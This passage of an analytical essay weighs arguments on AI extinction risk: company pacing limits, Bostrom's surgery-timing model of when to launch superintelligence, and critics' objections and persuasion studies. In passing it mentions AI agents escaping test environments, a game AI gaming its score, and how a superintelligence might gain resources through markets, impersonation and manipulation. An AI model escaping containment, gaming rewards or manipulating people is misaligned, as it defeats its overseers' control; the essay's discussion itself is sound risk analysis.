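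In the two-company example, outside evaluators would provide evidence that a rival has stopped, and legal limits could provide the penalty. Anthropic's step provides evidence about only one company, and even that evidence may be hard to share. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. Rivals therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust, which is difficult because distrust between them is the reason they are racing.

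Pachocki suggested a measure that is easier to publish. In November he proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Companies would promise not to go below each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

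A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future, and that every leading company should be willing to promise the same. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety methods grows.

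Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. But Kaplan objected that perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so he thinks it misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that perplexity is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company could then keep its promise on perplexity while its models still improved quickly by another measure.

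Both companies now say they want limits, and each has published figures it used to keep secret. This should help them trust each other, but it doesn't give anyone else a say. Companies would impose Pachocki's limits on themselves, so the people who agreed to put the revolver down could also decide when to pick it up again. Amodei does write that "society must have a say", and his second essay on pacing proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a law could penalize a company that raced ahead and give voters some control over the risk, at least in the countries that passed it.

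## Risky surgery for a fatal condition

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because it leaves out what people might lose by refusing to play. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes, and if superintelligence could save most of them, each day of delay would mean losing those lives.

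Bostrom imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months. The patient might die during an operation, but if it succeeds, they will live many more years in better health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because without superintelligence everyone alive today will be dead within decades.

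The paper shocked Häggström, who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction. Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, but he argues that the possible gains can outweigh even a large risk.

As a parity argument, the comparison goes like this:

1. A patient who is dying of heart disease may reasonably accept an operation that could kill them at once.
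2. It is reasonable because the disease will kill them anyway, and success would bring many more years.
3. Everyone alive today will die anyway, and superintelligence might bring them many more years.
4. So it can be reasonable to build superintelligence even if it might kill everyone.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He estimates that people alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average.

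Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The threshold rule gives the same answer. A failed launch destroys the 1,400 years people would have had if it had succeeded, and never launching gives up 1,360 of them, so the precaution threshold is 1,360 / 1,400, or about 97 percent.

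The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, people would have 60 years instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67 percent.

### How long to wait

A heart patient can also postpone the operation in the hope that surgeons will find a safer method, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom's second model is about this choice. It uses four quantities:

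- m0 is the yearly death rate before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p is the chance that a launch at a given moment would kill everyone.
- k is the rate at which safety research shrinks p. If p falls by a tenth of its value each year, k is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

Waiting a little longer has three effects on a person's expected years of life. Per year of waiting, they are:

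1. The person lives through the wait, which adds 1 year.
2. The launch becomes safer. Its risk falls by k × p, and success is worth 1/m1 years, so this adds k × p / m1.
3. The person may die before the launch. The chance is m0, and the loss is the (1 − p) / m1 years that they could have expected from it.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the two gains exceed the loss:

1 + k × p / m1 > m0 × (1 − p) / m1

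Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms with p gives

p > (m0 − m1) / (m0 + k)

People should therefore wait until the risk falls to the level on the right, then launch. If safety research achieves nothing, k is zero and that level is 97 percent, as in the first model. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the level is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 percent.

If the risk starts at 20 percent, it falls to 18.6 percent after ln(0.20 / 0.186) / 0.105 years, or about eight months. If it starts at 50 percent, falling to the same level takes a little over nine years. The waits in this table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the formula.

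| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

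The wait before launch is longest when progress is neither very slow nor very fast. Very slow progress is a reason to launch early, because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also keeps the wait short, because researchers soon finish most of the work.

In the 10 percent row, people launch at a risk slightly higher than that of one pull in Russian roulette. Bostrom would say the comparison is no objection, because a roulette player isn't already dying.

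If the chance of extinction starts at 50 percent, waiting nine years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, even though a fifth of the people in the model die before the launch. If it starts at 20 percent, waiting eight months adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120. Waiting ten years instead would reduce life expectancy by about 9 percent but cut the chance of extinction to 7 percent.

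### A patient with forty years left

The case for operating on the heart patient is easy to accept because the patient has only months to live, whereas most people alive today have decades. A closer comparison is a surgeon offering a healthy 33-year-old an operation against old age, with an 18.6 percent chance of dying today and 1,400 more years of life if it works. Some people would accept, but many would refuse. The parity argument isn't very persuasive when people disagree this much about the familiar case.

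The model also overstates how fast people are dying. A death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean 200 million deaths a year among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 percent. This lower rate is consistent with an average of 40 remaining years, because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. A constant rate of 2.5 percent places many of their deaths too early, so a short delay appears to cause about three times as many deaths as it would.

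If the formula uses the actual death rate and the risk still falls by 10 percent a year, people should wait until the risk is about 6 percent. That takes 11 years if the risk starts at 20 percent and 20 years if it starts at 50 percent. The correct waits are somewhat shorter, because the death rate would rise as today's population aged, but the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent is still years rather than months.

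One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 470 days. If a successful launch would end nearly all deaths at once, a year's delay saves lives on balance when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. This counts only people alive today.

The best time to launch also depends on a person's current death rate. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects superintelligence to give everyone, so for them waiting is worthwhile as long as it makes the launch any safer, at least until they get older. Someone with a death rate of 25 percent a year should want to launch at any risk below about 70 percent.

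Bostrom recognizes this conflict. He thinks people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off favors speed. But a heart patient accepts the risk only for themselves, whereas whoever launches the AI imposes it on everyone, including people who would have refused.

### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care more about the next decade than about a decade a thousand years away. Bostrom accounts for this with a 3 percent discount rate, so a year of life counts for about 3 percent less for each year people wait for it. This alone lowers the limit in the choice between now and never from 97 percent to 44 percent. If success adds only 20 years, the same discount lowers the limit from 33 percent to 15 percent.

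He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, which makes people more eager to launch. Finally, he adds risk aversion, so that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Here is what each change does when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
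| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting, and life twice as good after the launch | None | 6.7 years |
| With both of those and risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

None of these changes makes the waits very long, and people who start with a 50 percent risk of killing everyone still launch when that risk is about 20 percent.

The risk aversion in the last row is rather mild. Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. The people in his model would also refuse, but before any discounting they would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining years. They would also flip the coin if winning raised their remaining years from 40 to 102. He takes this degree of risk aversion from studies of how people trade off lengths of life, which didn't cover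 spans of 1,400 years.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice, but in his basic case the potential gain is money. According to Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which is also true in Jones's later slides. If AI also makes people live longer, they should accept much more risk.

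Jones and Bostrom agree that most of the case for running a large risk comes from the hope of longer life. Someone who expects superintelligence to make people rich but not to do much about aging therefore has no reason to accept Bostrom's higher limits.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks safety research will go faster at some stages than at others. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once one exists, they can run it in a closed environment, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to help with the research. He expects very rapid progress for the first few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as the remaining problems get harder.

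A pause is therefore most valuable just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts for months or a few years. When people can also choose how fast to build the system, it is often best to speed up. Bostrom's summary of his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means developing the system quickly and then taking care over its deployment.

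He also considers what to do if nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. In this model, the starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five.

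Even such a crude test is informative. By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk to 40 percent. A pass lowers it further, to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, whereas a launch date fixed in advance can't adjust to the results. Unless the system starts out very dangerous, they typically launch within a year or two. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results, unlike NASA's managers on the night before the Challenger launch.

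The advice to hurry makes sense only if developers can pause once they have built the system. By then it will be worth more than ever, and rivals may be close behind. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead taking extra precautions, but he observes that nobody clearly leads at present and that any lead is only a few months. He also lists many ways other pauses could go wrong. For example, work could move to less careful countries, computing power could accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends, or a temporary halt could become permanent.

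Most of Bostrom's models also contain no danger from AI until the launch. In one variation, the death rate doubles once developers have built the system, because AI that advanced might spread bioweapons or set off a major war. But even that variation adds no danger while the system is being built. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) also compares the safety people gain by waiting with the danger they face meanwhile, but it includes two earlier dangers, one from using today's systems and one from training stronger ones. AI agents have already escaped from test environments, so it seems wrong to treat the development period as safe.

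In Gan's main example, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A company that first puts all its computing power into safety research, and then follows the same development path up to a year late, cuts the chance to 8 percent. Its customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. This nearly reverses Bostrom's advice, because the company pauses development at the start and hurries later. Gan grants that research may be more productive later, but a late pause doesn't reduce the dangers that come before it.

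These figures rest on guesses by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, which is k in Bostrom's formula. Gan's example assumes that a company working only on safety halves the danger every 2.9 months, a fall of about 94 percent a year. If the risk in Bostrom's model fell that fast, people should wait a little over a year and launch at a risk below 1 percent. If it fell 10 percent a year, they should launch at a risk of 18.6 percent. The formula can therefore support great caution or very little, and nobody knows which speed is closer to the truth.

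### Whose lives count

Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only what happens to people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts people who would be born later. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because eight billion people lose the rest of their lives, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse.

Critics in an online discussion of the paper said this assumption settles the answer in advance. If only the present generation matters, and only superintelligence can save it from death, then of course people should gamble a great deal on superintelligence. One critic added that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have staked humanity's future on any slim chance of immortality, and we might not be here.

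Bostrom replied that he doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth working out. He also said that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who haven't been conceived yet. A critic answered that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on benefits for people alive today.

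The assumption has a very large effect, but it doesn't settle everything, since people in the model sometimes wait for many years. One reader tested its effect by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. The second row of the table applies this to Bostrom's two cases. The third row is for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and uses an invented 0.1 percent chance each year that something other than AI destroys it. The risk from AI again falls by 10 percent a year.

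| What counts | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life for people alive today | 18.6% | 8 months | 9 years |
| The same, minus a tenth for future generations | About 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Only humanity's survival | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |

In the last row, the only drawback of waiting is the danger from sources other than AI, so people should wait until AI is very safe. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can be right on an impersonal view if they make extinction less likely.

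The table also shows a limit of the surgery analogy. Every person has a fatal condition, but humanity doesn't, because new people replace those who die. Someone who cares about the species would therefore be approving a dangerous operation on a patient who may be fairly healthy.

Neither view fully accounts for what people want when they care about others. Critics said that most people want their children to live and humanity to continue, and that counting only their own years of life leaves this out. Bostrom discusses the first wish in the paper, where he says that a grandparent may want to wait for a grandchild's sake, but younger people may want to hurry for their parents' sake, so he thinks the two roughly cancel out. He said that the wish for humanity to continue belongs in an analysis from the impersonal view, which he had planned and then put off. That is a fair description of his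 paper, but it doesn't answer the objection. If people alive today want humanity to survive, extinction would frustrate that wish, so even a view that counts only existing people has a reason to include it.

Häggström expects that ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He cites no survey, so this is a guess. But if he is right, launching at an 18.6 percent risk would mean overruling most people about their own good, which he calls paternalism.

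### A gamble or a sacrifice

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability in his model can also stand for the share of the population he expects to die. One critic pointed out that this makes a 97 percent chance that everyone dies equivalent, in the simplest model, to killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer it to the gamble, because the survivors could have children.

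Bostrom gave three replies. He first said that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97 percent, and was never meant to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what it omits. This answers the objection to the number 97, but the critic pointed out that the later models have the same feature at lower risks. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, people launch when it reaches 32 percent, which is still equivalent to sacrificing more than two billion people.

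He also said that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. Many people think killing is worse than letting people die. But a company that launches a system with a 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting something happen, so the distinction doesn't clearly help.

His last reply is stronger. He argues that the sacrifice leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives. The gamble treats everyone alike, and people who care about equality may prefer it for that reason, but they would have to care about equality a great deal to prefer a large chance that nobody survives.

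### Other ways to live longer

The heart patient's surgeon has no other treatment to offer, but humanity might have an alternative to superintelligence, since ordinary medical research could slow aging. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years instead of soon, because most people alive today could expect to live to see the launch.

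His critics complained that he treats such a breakthrough as a special case and never estimates how likely it is. Even a modest advance would lengthen the wait under his formula. If medicine doubled people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years, m0 would fall to 1/80, and people should wait until the risk was down to 10 percent. The eight-month wait would become six and a half years, and the nine-year wait would become fifteen.

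Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile, but said it had been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late. Some readers also suggested cryonics, which preserves people's bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that today's methods preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up.

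Critics and Bostrom can both be right. Slow progress in the past is a reason not to count on a cure for aging, but an analysis that attributes 1,400 years of life to superintelligence should also include whatever other medicine is likely to achieve.

### When the qualifications disappear

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone calls the advice reckless, Bostrom can answer that it is only the result of a calculation from one point of view, and not his own advice. Häggström thinks Bostrom is also responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leave the one about humanity's survival for later.

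The charge is partly unfair. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is subtitled *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, its abstract mentions "a person-affecting stance", and philosophers normally work out what follows from contested assumptions. But the abstract opens by stating flatly that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery and not like Russian roulette, and the conclusion repeats the claim without the qualification. In the copy on his website, Bostrom also writes that it "becomes clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, while in the copy he posted for discussion, this only "becomes plausible".

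Most people will see the paper's slogan without reading its appendices. In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the abstract in a post titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, but the abstract doesn't explain what a person-affecting stance is. When a critic predicted that people would cite the paper as a vague case for going faster, Bostrom said that this was plausible and that it happens to much of his work.

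Häggström was especially worried that Dario Amodei would read the paper and feel encouraged to race ahead. Seven months after it came out, Amodei called for a slowdown, partly because he thinks today's models have made safety research much more productive. Bostrom gives the same reason for pausing at a late stage of development, so he and Amodei may disagree mainly about whether that stage has arrived.

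## Which objections answer the claim being made

Critics raise some objections to nearly every comparison in this debate, whether it involves aliens, planes or surgeons. They say that AI is nothing like an asteroid, that warnings serve the companies that issue them, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, or that nobody can build such an AI. Such an objection answers the argument only if its truth would change the chance of disaster, the size of the loss, the share of the risk that the precaution removes, what people give up by taking the precaution, or who may decide.

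| What would change | An objection that would change it |
|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | The engineers' ten percent is far too high |
| Size of the loss | People would lose power but survive |
| Share of the risk removed | Nobody has a plan that would make superintelligence safe |
| Cost of the precaution | A halt would delay cures |
| Who may decide | The people at risk never agreed to it |

An objection can pass the test and still not change the decision. If a long halt is justified only when the chance of catastrophe is above 5 percent, and safety research when it is above 0.1 percent, then an objection that lowers the estimate from 10 percent to 2 percent would defeat the case for the halt but not the case for the research. Critics should therefore say which precaution they are arguing against.

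### "AI is nothing like an asteroid"

An asteroid is rock and AI is software, but that difference alone does not undermine a comparison between them. A critic also has to explain what follows from it. For example, people can copy software, but whether that matters depends on what the comparison is meant to show.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, for example, serve several purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from military strategy to domestic safety rules. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The fact that people can copy software but not warheads doesn't undermine this statement, because copying doesn't make extinction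 any less bad and, if anything, makes a dangerous AI harder to contain.

The same difference matters a great deal to UN Secretary-General António Guterres's suggestion of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, but a finished AI model is a set of files that someone could send abroad. AI inspections would therefore remove a smaller share of the risk than nuclear inspections do, unless inspectors caught dangerous models during training, when developers still need large data centers.

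### Who gains from the warning

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims about AI's transformative effects as central to AI companies' sales pitch to investors. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) calls belief in existential risk an ideological distraction inflated by a financial bubble.

A motive like this does weaken testimony about the probability. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent, and then an AI executive warns that the danger is real. If the executive would give that warning 90 percent of the time when the danger was real and 10 percent of the time when it wasn't, the listener's estimate should rise to 32 percent. But if the executive would give it 80 percent of the time even without any danger, because the warning is good for business, the estimate should rise only to 5.6 percent.

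The motive makes the warning almost worthless as evidence, so the listener's estimate stays at roughly 5 percent, where other evidence had put it, rather than falling to zero. Similarly, Price quotes a complaint from The Washington Post that claims about AI risk "sound closer to a religion than research". That may be a reason to distrust the people who make the claims, but it is not evidence that the danger is small.

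The motive can't affect the conditional claim. An insurance salesman may exaggerate the chance of a fire, so a household shouldn't take his word for it. But if the chance is 0.2 percent, the $900 policy from the earlier example is still worth buying, and anyone can check that without trusting the salesman.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that companies gain from these warnings in the way critics suppose. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played risks down, and warnings of extinction tend to invite regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. (Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. A suspicious reader could discount the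 paper for that reason, but its premises are there for anyone to check.)

Suspicion is more useful when a company recommends a particular precaution. An executive who warns of extinction and then proposes that AI companies regulate themselves has an obvious interest in letting those companies set the rules, so listeners should want independent evidence that self-regulation would remove much of the risk.

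### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Nature's 2023 editorial is a well-known version of the complaint that doomsday talk draws attention away from what AI is doing now, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing bias. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write bills about future AI.
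2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the money and caused the worry. As for politicians, California's governor signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

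They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported but accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, removing bias and toxic material from training data might help with present harms but do nothing about a rogue superintelligence.

Under the relevance test, distraction is an objection about the harm precautions can cause. If warnings of extinction keep people from fixing biased systems that then stay in use, that harm belongs in C. But the harm comes from publicity, and some precautions need very little publicity. A government could, for example, fund safety research without publicizing warnings of extinction.

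Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether headlines about AI as an existential threat make people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the topic would differ between groups.

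Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
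| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the two increases in the first row and the February increase in the second were statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The only sign of distraction was the drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and didn't recur in June with a larger sample. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

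This is good evidence against the objection as a claim about public concern. But Nature's editors were worried about investment and regulation, and ratings on a ten-point scale don't measure how ministers spend their time or foundations their money. Swoboda and colleagues cite evidence from Grunewald that comes closer to measuring this. While talk of extinction was spreading, online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and organizations working on it kept their funding. Nobody knows whether AI ethics would have received more attention and money without that talk.

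### When critics deny the danger

Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argued in a 2025 paper in the Journal of Cyber Policy that fears of an all-powerful AI are misplaced. If Mueller is right, the probability p is close to zero, and there is no reason to treat AI like the plane or the asteroid. This objection addresses the argument directly, but to succeed it must show that p is too low to justify a response.

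Suppose a reader is 95 percent sure that Mueller is right, and would put the risk at 10 percent if he is wrong. The overall risk is then 0.5 percent, which is below the 5 percent threshold for a halt but five times the 0.1 percent threshold for safety research. To reject the research too, the reader would have to be more than 99 percent sure that Mueller is right.

According to Georgia Tech, where Mueller teaches, one of the paper's reasons is that computer scientists can't agree on what artificial general intelligence means. That is true but irrelevant, because a system can be dangerous whatever people call it.

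Another objection is that AI always works toward a goal that people have given it. In one boat-racing video game, an AI learned to circle the course because this scored more points than winning the race. Mueller regards this as a glitch in the scoring and says that programmers can correct such mistakes. They can in a video game, but the glitch is also a small version of King Midas's mistake, and the dispute is about whether people could still correct such a mistake in a system far more capable than they are.

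Experts disagree about whether people could keep advanced AI under control. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI. Thirty-five percent agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, while 51 percent expected sufficiently advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Mueller's point that AI doesn't act autonomously "right now" is also outdated, now that AI agents have escaped from test environments.

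Mueller adds that an AI would need robots, electricity and infrastructure to take over, much as Richards and colleagues argue with their checkpoints. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could get resources by making money on financial markets, or by impersonating people and manipulating public opinion. Mueller also argues that the laws of physics limit a machine's size and computing power. These limits exist, but they are reassuring only if they lie below the point at which AI becomes dangerous.

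These arguments could reasonably lower someone's estimate, but they don't come close to justifying 99 percent certainty. Mueller also recommends leaving medical AI to drug regulators and doctors, and data scraping to copyright law, instead of making universal rules for AI. This advice concerns which precautions work best, and it could be right even if superintelligence is possible.

### How vivid comparisons persuade

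The same test should apply to defenders of the comparisons. Adding children and a smoky cabin to the plane story makes it more moving, but it changes nothing on the list, including the probability that AI will kill everyone.

Vividness still persuades people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about one of several AI risks. Every story increased concern, but stories about an individual victim increased it more than versions that used statistics. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one that didn't come from a real news report.

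Other experiments have measured how people respond to warnings about AI, but none described here tested the plane, asteroid or alien analogies. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that likened AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterward, participants viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether their views about humans losing control of AI had changed. Because participants read all the excerpts, the results don't show how much the nuclear comparison contributed.

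At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes and then discussed objections with a moderator. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the risk among 89 people rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and by 12 percentage points among those who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. The study had no control group and Soares co-wrote it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

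Experts in Field's survey hardly changed their views either. Each read one of four texts, such as an excerpt by Stuart Russell or a news article that didn't mention extinction, and none of the texts had a significant effect. Only 87 of the 111 continued past the reading, so Field could easily have missed a small effect.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports odd results from four informal polls of about 570 Americans. In the main poll, participants estimated P(doom) before and after reading one of eleven arguments. Their estimates rose by about 1.3 percent on average. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling reason to think that AI threatens humanity, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. In an earlier poll that listed counterarguments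 under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is awkward for the plane analogy because that analogy relies on what the engineers think. A commenter suggested that the experts' figure of about 5 percent may have lowered participants' estimates, which had started at a median of 11 percent.

Campaigners have a further reason not to rely on warnings about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The results show which messages people prefer but don't show which ones change their minds, and a warning can be correct even if it is unpopular.

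### From some precaution to a ban

Persuading people that something should be done is easier than showing that a ban is the right response. After the Harvard event, 96 percent of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, up from 93 percent before it. In a 2023 poll, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the same statement. That statement doesn't name a precaution, so people who want more research grants and people who want to close the data centers can both agree with it.

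Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, and a ban would remove 80 percent of that risk but sacrifice 5 percent of the value a catastrophe would destroy. The ban passes the threshold rule. But suppose strict testing would remove half the risk and sacrifice only 0.5 percent, and each measure would remove the same share of whatever risk the other left.

| Precaution | Average loss avoided | Cost | Net gain |
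|---|---|---|---|
| Strict testing | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Ban | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Both | 9% | 5.5% | 3.5% |

With these invented numbers, testing alone is best, even though a ban is much better than doing nothing. If testing removed only a tenth of the risk, the ban alone would be best. Someone who wants a ban therefore has to show that less drastic measures would do too little. The analogy of refusing to board a plane doesn't help show this, because the passenger is choosing only between flying and staying home.
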